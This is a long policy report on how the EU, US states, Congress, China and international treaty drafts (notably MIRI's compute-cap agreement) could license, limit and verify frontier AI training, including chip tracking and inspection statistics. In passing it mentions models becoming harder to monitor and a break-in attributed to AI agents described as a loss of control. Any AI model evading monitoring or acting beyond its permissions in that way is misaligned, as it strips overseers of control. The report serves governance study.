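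Suppose a lab in California trains a model partly at home and partly in a rented data centre in Abu Dhabi, then sells access to it worldwide. The United States has authority over the lab and, through chip export licences, some control over the data centre. The United Arab Emirates can inspect the data centre or close it. The European Union can set conditions for selling the model to a bank in Paris, and China can keep it off the Chinese market. None of these governments currently requires the lab to get permission before it trains the model.

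### How European law reaches a Californian lab

The EU's AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the European market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located" in the EU, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. A lab with no European office or server has still placed its model on the market if a bank in Paris can reach the model over the internet. A lab that sells through another company stays responsible for its model unless it explicitly excludes the European market, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains.

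Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under Article 55, the provider of a model above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for presumed systemic risk must also test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

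A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities do not create one, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has many users or can operate other software, according to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The threshold may change, since the Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* lists it as under review.

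Some of these duties cover how the model was trained. To do business in Europe, a lab must have a policy for complying with European copyright law, even if it trained the model entirely in Texas and Abu Dhabi. A lab can ignore this duty if it never intends to sell in Europe.

The rules on internal use are less clear. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the act also covers a model that a company uses internally if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A lab that used an unreleased model to screen European customers for fraud would probably meet this test, but one that used it to write code for the next model could argue that no customer depended on it. Recital 97, part of the act's introductory text, states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But a recital only guides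 interpretation, and this one also exempts models that a lab uses solely for research before placing them on the market.

### What the Commission can order, and what it has done

The European Commission does not license models before release, but under its *Article 93* it can ask a provider to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. Officials may talk to the provider before making a request, and if the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. A lab could therefore have something close to a conditional licence, negotiated after release.

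A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a lab with a turnover of €40 billion, that could be €1.2 billion, far more than the fines in most American export cases.

The Commission gained its powers on 2 August 2026 and has so far mostly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and outside evaluation. It sent another set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

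The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again about their safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the labs had changed as a result, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. By late November it had neither announced a fine nor restricted a frontier model under these powers.

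The Commission may not yet be able to judge the labs' answers. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that it was still building secure environments where it could test the most advanced models itself. Campaigners and researchers who wrote to EU leaders in November pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what the labs declare about themselves. They wanted officials to be able to check figures such as training compute and test results.

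Enforcement also carries a trade risk. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory and to limit their access to American chips. That December the US Trade Representative's office named European companies that could face retaliation, including the French AI lab Mistral. The Supreme Court has since ruled out tariffs under IEEPA, but Washington has other trade laws and can still restrict access to the chips. Despite the threats, the EU fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 under a digital law other than the AI Act, etailment reported. The EU did postpone the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, but European companies had also asked for a delay, and the powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

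### American state laws and the federal bill

The United States has no federal licence for training or releasing a model, so the main binding rules on frontier safety come from individual states. California's law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law does not require an outside audit. New York's law will create an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has a related law, SB 315. California's law matters most for labs because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there, but even California does not require labs to wait for approval.

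The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would set national rules. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as a company grows:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department.
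- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers owners, offices and contacts. The registration clause sets no safety test, although it resembles a requirement to get permission to train. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a company that has spent at least $1 billion.

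The bill's emergency power is much stronger. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

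This power would let the US government stop a dangerous training run quickly, but it would be a poor way to enforce a compute cap agreed with China. A run could exceed the cap without posing an imminent danger, and an official would have to identify a new emergency every 90 days. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A future secretary could still try to repeat the June 2026 order by citing foreign military intelligence instead.

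Trahan has changed her position on state laws. The July version would have stopped US states from imposing new safety transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. Her office told Saxena, for *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that on 19 November she instead proposed a federal minimum, which would allow stricter state laws to survive. The federal 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident would probably replace California's usual 15-day deadline, but a US state could still require a report within 48 hours.

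Obernolte had not agreed to the new version by the end of November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. In the new Congress the Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster and of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The White House wants a "minimally burdensome national standard". It has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in February it told Utah's senate leader that a frontier safety bill there was "unfixable". That bill then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

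Some members of Congress want to go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also describes a planned bill that would ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist. These bills come closest to requiring permission to train a model, and a president who opposes slowing AI development would probably veto them.

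### Approval before release in China

China requires developers to get approval before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a category that covers most chatbots. Under rules in force since August 2023, the company assesses the service's security and files the results with its local branch of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The branch tests the service and passes the application to the national office, which publishes a list of registered services. The list had 302 entries at the end of 2024.

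The tests mainly concern what a chatbot writes, so a model could pass and still be very good at finding software flaws. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including threats to the political system, discrimination and breaches of privacy. When testers draw 1,000 of these questions, at least 900 answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer.

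The 2023 rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China. DeepSeek can therefore train a model and use it internally without registering it. It is unclear whether publishing the weights on a foreign website counts as serving the Chinese public. The regulator can have foreign labs' services blocked, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in China, so Beijing cannot influence how they train by threatening their sales there.

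### Who holds which power

The table shows the main powers over frontier models in late 2026. "Foreign access" means use by people outside the lab's home state.

| Stage | United States | European Union | China | Other host states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licenses exports and some uses abroad | Member states license exports of chipmaking machines | Can tell companies not to buy foreign chips; controls some minerals | Taiwan can restrict exports; Malaysia plans disclosure rules |
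| Training | No federal approval; some state rules on safety plans | Notice and documentation if the lab means to sell in Europe | No general approval; informal pressure | Can regulate or close local data centres |
| Internal use | Risk summaries in California | Covered if tied to a service or to rights in the EU; otherwise unclear | Exempt from the 2023 rules | Almost nothing |
| Release | Voluntary testing, backed by pressure | No prior approval; can restrict or recall | Registration and security assessment | Mostly general laws, such as privacy |
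| Foreign access | Claims power through export controls | Little power outside the EU | Can restrict technology exports | Can block a service locally |
| Sale | Consumer law and government contracts | AI Act duties and fines | Only approved services | Privacy and consumer law; local bans |

Host states have the least control over training and internal use. Their strongest tool is usually the threat to cut a lab off from its customers, and a model has no customers until the lab releases it. If the Californian lab used its model only for in-house research, officials in Paris might learn of it only after an incident. Abu Dhabi could insist on knowing what runs in its data centre, but the lab could move its next training run elsewhere.

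Two governments can also give a lab conflicting orders. If the June 2026 order had come after 2 August, the Commission could have demanded access to evaluate Fable, but the order would have barred the Commission's testers as foreign nationals. Anthropic would have had to defy one government or the other unless Washington granted a licence. Neither government has published a procedure for resolving such a conflict.

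### Leaving a country or keeping a product out

A lab that dislikes a host state's rules can withhold its product. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to go. Google launched its Bard chatbot in most of the world that May but kept it out of the EU until July, after the Irish privacy regulator asked for more information. In 2024 Meta, citing uncertainty about regulation, used its licence terms to bar European companies from using the Llama models that could process images. Anyone in Europe could still find a copy of the weights, but a company that used one risked a lawsuit.

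A host state can sometimes win changes to a product by keeping it out. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. The service returned about four weeks later with more information for users, a way for them to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check. OpenAI did not have to make its models less capable.

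When a lab withholds a model from a host state, the lab loses sales and the state's companies lose a useful tool. The state is still exposed to harm from the model. For example, criminals elsewhere could use it to attack European companies that are unable to buy it. Labs are less likely to give up a bigger market, which is why the EU can demand more than Italy could alone.

Moving the company is harder, because a frontier lab needs staff, chips and very large data centres, and American export controls would still apply to the chips in most destinations. The country it leaves may also still assert authority over it, as China did when it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus. If a lab moves to another US state, the state it left can still regulate what it sells to residents there. Moving a single training run is easier, since a lab can rent computing power abroad without moving its staff.

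### Certifying countries instead of companies

A group of researchers has proposed an international answer to both problems. Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would create an international organisation to certify countries. The system would work in four steps:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for AI, such as licensing and testing the most capable models.
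2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and enforces them against its own companies.
3. The organisation checks the country's laws and how well its regulator enforces them, then certifies the country or refuses to.
4. Members ban imports of products that contain or depend on AI from uncertified countries, and stop selling those countries advanced chips.

The trade ban resembles the Montreal Protocol's ban on trading CFCs with non-members. The certification model comes partly from civil aviation. When American officials decided in January 2014 that India's aviation regulator did not meet international standards, Indian airlines could not add new flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors, and the Americans restored its rating in April 2015. The restriction applied to every Indian airline, including careful ones, so all of them had a reason to want a better regulator.

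An AI lab would be in a similar position. It could lose its foreign customers because its government failed to control a careless rival, so it might press for stricter enforcement. But it might also help its government hide a breach, because the whole country could lose its certificate if the rival were exposed.

The home state would keep the power to license its labs, and international staff would not need to see any model's weights. Whether it gained by joining would depend on who else had joined. Suppose its companies earn $40 billion a year from foreign sales of AI, and complying with the standards would cost them $10 billion. Joining pays only if members account for enough of those sales:

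member states' share of foreign sales × $40 billion > $10 billion

The share must exceed 25%. A few small countries could not exert enough pressure, but the EU, Japan and Britain together might. The calculation leaves out military advantage, which a government may value more than the sales.

A country that stayed out of the agreement could offer labs looser rules. A lab that moved there would lose its customers in member states and its supply of new chips, so the offer would appeal mainly to labs that needed neither. China would be the hardest country to persuade to join, because its labs have a large home market and could benefit if certified competitors had to slow down.

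Customs officers would struggle to enforce the import ban because they cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car. Governments could instead make importers prove where their products came from, as the United States does for goods linked to Xinjiang, which it presumes were made with forced labour. This would work better for a large carmaker that keeps records than for a freelance programmer using a downloaded model. A sensible first version of the ban would cover access to AI services but not ordinary goods.

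Such bans might also break world trade rules. In a 1998 case, the World Trade Organization's appeals body accepted that a country could in principle restrict shrimp imports because of how foreigners caught the shrimp, which was with nets that killed sea turtles. But it ruled against the United States because American officials had applied the policy unfairly to some countries. An AI certificate would be more likely to survive a challenge if any country could earn it on the same terms, but members would probably be tempted to deny it to their rivals.

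Certifying a country also depends on its government's honesty. An inspector can read a licensing law and interview the regulator without learning that officials ignored an illegal training run. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could also move a forbidden project into a military programme and keep its certificate. Inspectors would need some way to look inside data centres to catch either kind of cheating, and that would make the scheme less appealing to governments that want to keep foreigners out of their labs.

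## What a binding limit on development would say

The certification scheme leaves its members to agree on standards later, but other researchers have already written limits on development in treaty language. An early example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would ban training above a set amount of compute. It borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which compares several such proposals.

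The most detailed draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The drafters believe superintelligence would lead to human extinction if labs built it with anything like present methods. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps the original thresholds. The drafters call their numbers best guesses, and in a companion version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, they admit that they are not well versed in international law.

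### Three thresholds for training

The MIRI draft sorts training runs by the compute they use:

| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 7.3 days | Up to 17 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | 7.3 days to 2 years | 17 minutes to 28 hours |
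| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Over 2 years | Over 28 hours |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | Over 73 days | Over 2.8 hours |

The times assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, as the drafters do. Each 8-bit operation counts as one full operation, so a lab could not lower its total by switching to less precise numbers.

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier developers. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Labs could keep running and selling access to these models, but nobody could train a successor on the same scale.

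Suppose a company in California wants to spend 5 × 10²² FLOP on a translation model, a run that 10,000 H100s could finish in under an hour and a half. The US government would first report the run to a new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, and give its staff supervised access to the code and data. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. A Chinese company would need the same two approvals. The company could use only techniques on an approved list, and the Technical Body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

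The Technical Body could exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and let some training runs for that work exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Sixteen chips

The draft would also require states to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared, monitored facility. A cluster is covered if its computing power exceeds that of 16 H100s or its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers fall just outside the rule, and adding a third would bring them under it. Owners could not avoid the rule by spreading chips between rooms, because it also counts chips together if they have fast connections or share a workload.

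Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The American rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies starts at about 760 H100s. The drafters set the threshold at 16 to match their training limits, since 16 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They admit that states would have trouble locating clusters this small.

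States would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find, register and consolidate their clusters. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, and private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely for permitted work.

Under the agreement, members could normally buy AI chips from each other, while outsiders would face a presumption of denial. The United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chipmaking machines, even one between two other members, so the Netherlands would need Beijing's consent before ASML could ship a machine to Japan.

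### Limits on research

If labs could not train larger models, they would try to get more from smaller ones. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training spread across many sites, and into faster or more efficient AI chips. The Technical Body would decide which of this research could continue under monitoring and which must stop. Members could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited research.

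Restrictions on research would interfere with a lab's work more than the compute limits do. Engineers who improve training methods might have to change jobs, and Nvidia might have to stop designing better AI chips. Each state would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked in restricted fields and place auditors in former AI companies. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

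### A council of two

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the Technical Body's decisions. The council could amend the agreement without a vote by the other parties. A country such as Britain or India could propose changes, but the United States and China could ignore them.

The draft places its duties on states, each of which agrees "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the training limits. Under the *Medellín* ruling, that wording would probably not bind OpenAI until Congress passed an implementing law. The drafters suggest that if the US government had to move chips into monitored facilities, it could use its power to take private property for public purposes, with compensation.

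Several deadlines start when the agreement enters into force, but no article specifies how states would ratify it or how many must do so. Since the council needs both the United States and China, negotiators would presumably require both to ratify it.

A state that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The other members could still act against it afterwards if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. A president seems very unlikely to ask the Senate to approve an exit clause that would require the United States to give up most of its AI industry.

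MIRI does not expect governments to accept all this at once. It describes an earlier stage in which the United States and China set up secure channels, exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems and warn each other before major training runs. The incident channel the two countries announced in September 2026 resembles the first step, but they have not publicly agreed to the other two.

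### Why drafters count compute

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute is used to train it, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. A lab can calculate a training run's compute in advance, and inspectors can count the chips. Compute is therefore a convenient trigger for a rule, although it is a weak indicator of danger by itself.

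The trigger also loses force as labs learn to do more with less. The drafters cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, faster than the halving in the earlier inspection example. If the cap stays fixed, its value in today's terms grows like this:

effective training compute = cap × (yearly improvement)^years

If training efficiency improves threefold a year, after three years a lab could get 3³ = 27 times as much effective training from the same compute cap. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the lab could get 6³ = 216 times as much.

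The members could lower the cap to compensate. To hold capability steady for three years, they would have to cut it as follows:

threefold: 10²⁴ ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10²² FLOP
sixfold: 10²⁴ ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach the first figure in 27 days and the second in less than four. The second is also below the threshold for reporting a run, so the members would have to lower that threshold too and monitor smaller clusters. The drafters warn that if this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They restrict research mainly to stop this process, so if a government accepted the compute cap but rejected the research limits, the cap would not stay effective for long.

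Progress can also come in jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress at the usual rate. An annual review like the one in Miotti and Wasil's treaty might come too late to respond to a discovery of that size.

Under the MIRI draft's faster procedure, the Technical Body's director-general could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. If either government objected, the old, higher cap would return. The draft defends the consensus rule as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but the rule also lets one government block a tighter cap while the existing one becomes less effective.

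### Computing after training

A training cap does not limit how much computing a lab uses to run a finished model. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, labs have improved results by letting models work through a problem at length before answering. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 500 uses roughly 100 times as much computing on the answer.

An existing model can also write training material for a new one. At two operations per parameter for each token, 10²⁴ FLOP spent on running V3, with its 37 billion active parameters, would pay for:

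10²⁴ ÷ (2 × 37 billion) ≈ 13.5 trillion tokens

That is nearly as much text as DeepSeek used to train V3. The European Commission counts the computing used to generate private synthetic data. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so it is unclear whether the draft would count that computing too. The Technical Body could keep the method off its list of approved techniques, but that list applies only to runs above 10²² FLOP.

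The drafters concentrated on training because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to developing superintelligence. They warned that controls on running models would have to be more invasive. The Hugging Face break-in makes it harder to defend a limit that doesn't cover what finished models do, though it does not show that OpenAI's agents could do AI research.

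### Waiting for a danger sign

Governments could choose a different kind of limit:

| Design | When the limit applies | Who decides | What a lab would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional agreement | When testers find an agreed danger sign | Government testing institutes | Accept audits now and stop if the sign appears |
| International agency | When its founding treaty provides | Member states, using inspectors' findings | Meet common standards and admit inspectors |
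| Joint laboratory | From the start | The governments that run it | Leave the most dangerous work to the laboratory |
| Red lines | When a lab attempts a listed activity | Each state, unless members create a common body | Avoid the listed activities |

*International Agreements on AI Safety* favours a conditional treaty. Training above a compute threshold would need strict oversight, and a network of government institutes could pause it if they judged the risks unacceptable. Labs could continue training until such a pause, so governments might find the treaty easier to accept than an immediate ban. Governments could also use that time to pass the necessary laws and train inspectors.

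It is difficult to agree on when a limit should take effect. Suppose two states promise to halt large training runs once a model can do a month of AI research without help. A lab close to that point would have a reason to test its model less rigorously or keep it away from the testers. Even honest testers might disagree about whether a model had reached that point, as the joint exercises among government institutes showed.

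The Hugging Face break-in has already produced such a disagreement. *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, in the Singaporean newspaper Zaobao, reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI said on 21 September 2026 that the traditional approach to safeguards was failing. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the same day that responsibility lay with the company's management rather than with a group of AI agents. A treaty that required a halt after a "serious loss of control" would allow both readings, so the drafters of a conditional agreement would need to name the test, the people who run it and the score.

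In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues against waiting for another warning. Scher and colleagues add that once a lab has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control the use of such models as well as their training. Governments would also have more chips to find by then.

### An agency that sets standards and inspects

An international agency has the most support from governments. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reported that 22 leaders had endorsed it. The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also suggest that UN members consider a new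 institution to write common standards, help check compliance and convene governments whenever an AI system passes certain capability thresholds.

The statement is a political commitment that does not create the institution or define the thresholds. It also does not ask labs to slow down or pause, as enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek report citing Politico, noted. Bringing governments together would not itself stop a training run, so the agency would need a treaty specifying what members must do next. Stubb personally prefers a body like the IAEA within the UN, but would leave this open so that nobody rejects the idea simply because the UN is involved.

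An agency could begin with duties that labs might accept, such as testing and incident reports, and add a limit later. It would need a country's consent to inspect labs there, just as the IAEA can inspect a country's nuclear plants because that country has accepted safeguards. Without the United States and China as members, the agency could set standards for most of the world and still have no right to enter the data centres of the leading labs.

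### One laboratory for the most dangerous work

In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a joint laboratory called the Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits of the consortium's work.

Research could continue without a race between companies, which partly answers the complaint about lost benefits. But the founders would have to agree on where to put the laboratory, who could work there and who would control the resulting model. The United States would also have to share technology that Trump has said he does not want to share. A member that copied the weights and left would take the project's main product with it.

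The private labs would lose their frontier research and perhaps many of their best staff. The labs could still sell services based on older models or build narrower ones. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project as a first step because nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, but they list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban they propose.

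### Red lines

A red line forbids a specific capability or activity, regardless of how much compute is involved. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A wider campaign in September 2025 asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

Automated AI research has become the main target of the 2026 proposals for a binding limit. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, calls on every country to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It also calls on governments to license models before development and again before release, and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets.

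Cheaper training would not by itself weaken a rule of this kind. The hard part is defining the activity it covers. If an agent writes the code for a lab's next model and an engineer approves each change, the lab has kept to the Beijing wording, even if the engineer approves 1,000 changes an hour, too many to review properly. Negotiators could instead ban AI systems from particular jobs, such as choosing and starting training runs, and inspectors could check a lab's records for violations. Labs would then have a reason to list a person in each of those jobs while an AI system did the work.

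### Objections and replies

Trump has said that Washington will not permit rules that "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The MIRI drafters concede that their agreement would give up useful capabilities, impose costs on industry and investors, and end the American lead. They reply that people could keep using today's models and developing AI for particular purposes. Those uses would not replace what a better general model might have done for medicine or science, so the case for the agreement depends on how likely catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey that the drafters cite, 38% of researchers from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could reasonably think the agreement gives up too much.

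Critics also fear that a ban would concentrate power in the states that enforce it. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a good argument against leaving the decision to the labs, but it does not justify letting two governments rewrite the rules for everyone else. A larger council would reduce those governments' power but slow decisions.

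The research limits are the most intrusive part. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and say they would keep the limits narrow. Their precedent is the American law that treats some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone, including a private company, creates it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that law violates free speech. A ban on publishing training methods would be harder to defend than a compute cap, because it would restrict what researchers say.

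The drafters assume that the United States and China will distrust each other, and let each use its own intelligence services to check compliance. Abecassis compares the agreement to a defensive coalition of former enemies against an urgent common threat. The comparison works only if both governments see the threat, and the drafters accept that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to stop, which better inspections would not change.

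Others think a limit would come too early, before anyone knows which models are dangerous. The drafters reply that this uncertainty is a reason to set the limit low. They also doubt that labs could safely use AI to solve the safety problem during a short pause, since the systems doing the work might be unsafe. They say a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want an agreement that could last for decades. They suggest lifting the limit after safety researchers have built up years of success, but leave the exact conditions open. Because the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the limit in place after the other thought it was safe to lift.

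### Which governments support a limit

No government has publicly endorsed the MIRI draft, a global compute cap or a joint laboratory with exclusive rights. The 22 leaders who signed the September call support testing and want to explore an agency, which is much less than a limit on development. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the original signatories, according to Zaobao. Aguirre's organisation reported that Trump told the UN General Assembly the day after the launch that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

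Some legislators want stricter limits than their governments do. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligent AI. In November the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development as well as a ban.

Some signatories of the September call, including the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates and the European Commission, could use their powers over chipmaking machines, data centres and market access to press for a limit without waiting for the United States or China. The call does not commit them to do so.

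## Detecting a breach and answering it

A government that limits its own labs needs to know whether labs in the other country are keeping to the same limit. For a cap on training compute, inspectors would have to establish that declared chips are where their owners say they are, that those chips do only the work their owners declare, and that nobody is running a large cluster in secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cheat would choose the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in declared data centres but find only 20% of secret data centres, a determined cheat would use a secret one, and the chance of catching it would be about 20%.

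The methods also differ in how much cooperation they need. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten of them on this basis. A government can use satellites and spies without permission, but it can visit a data centre only with the other country's consent. Some other methods depend on special rules for the hardware.

### Counting chips from the factory

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early and influential design for checking training runs. The design starts with an international directory of who owns each advanced chip. Monitors would register chips as they left the factory, and owners would report every resale or breakage. The directory would reveal little about a lab's work. Monitors would need to watch only a few factories, because TSMC does most of the advanced packaging for AI chips and only three companies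 make the high-bandwidth memory.

Chips that companies have already sold would be harder to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data, which covers 20.2 million frontier AI chips and links 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Governments could probably trace many of the others, but the paper estimates that about a million might stay unaccounted for. One per cent of those would be enough for a secret cluster of 10,000 chips.

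Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal from a trusted server and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = reply time in milliseconds × 300 km ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server in 10 milliseconds is within 1,500 km of it. Such a reply could confirm that a chip registered in Virginia is not in Shanghai, but it could not show which building the chip is in. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software to estimate a chip's location. Exporters also need to know where chips end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) focuses on checks that governments could introduce within about a year.

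### Inspecting a random sample

In Shavit's design, an inspector compares a chip's serial number with the directory, reads a log of the chip's recent activity and looks for signs of tampering. Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the declared chips is irregular and inspectors pick n at random, the chance that they find at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Each pick has a 1 − f chance of landing on a regular chip, so (1 − f)ⁿ is the chance that every pick does. Suppose a lab declares 100,000 chips and has used 1,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. With 300 inspections, the chance of finding one is:

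1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The same 300 inspections would work about as well for a million chips, as long as 1% were irregular. If only 0.1% were irregular, the chance of finding at least one would fall to 26%, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%.

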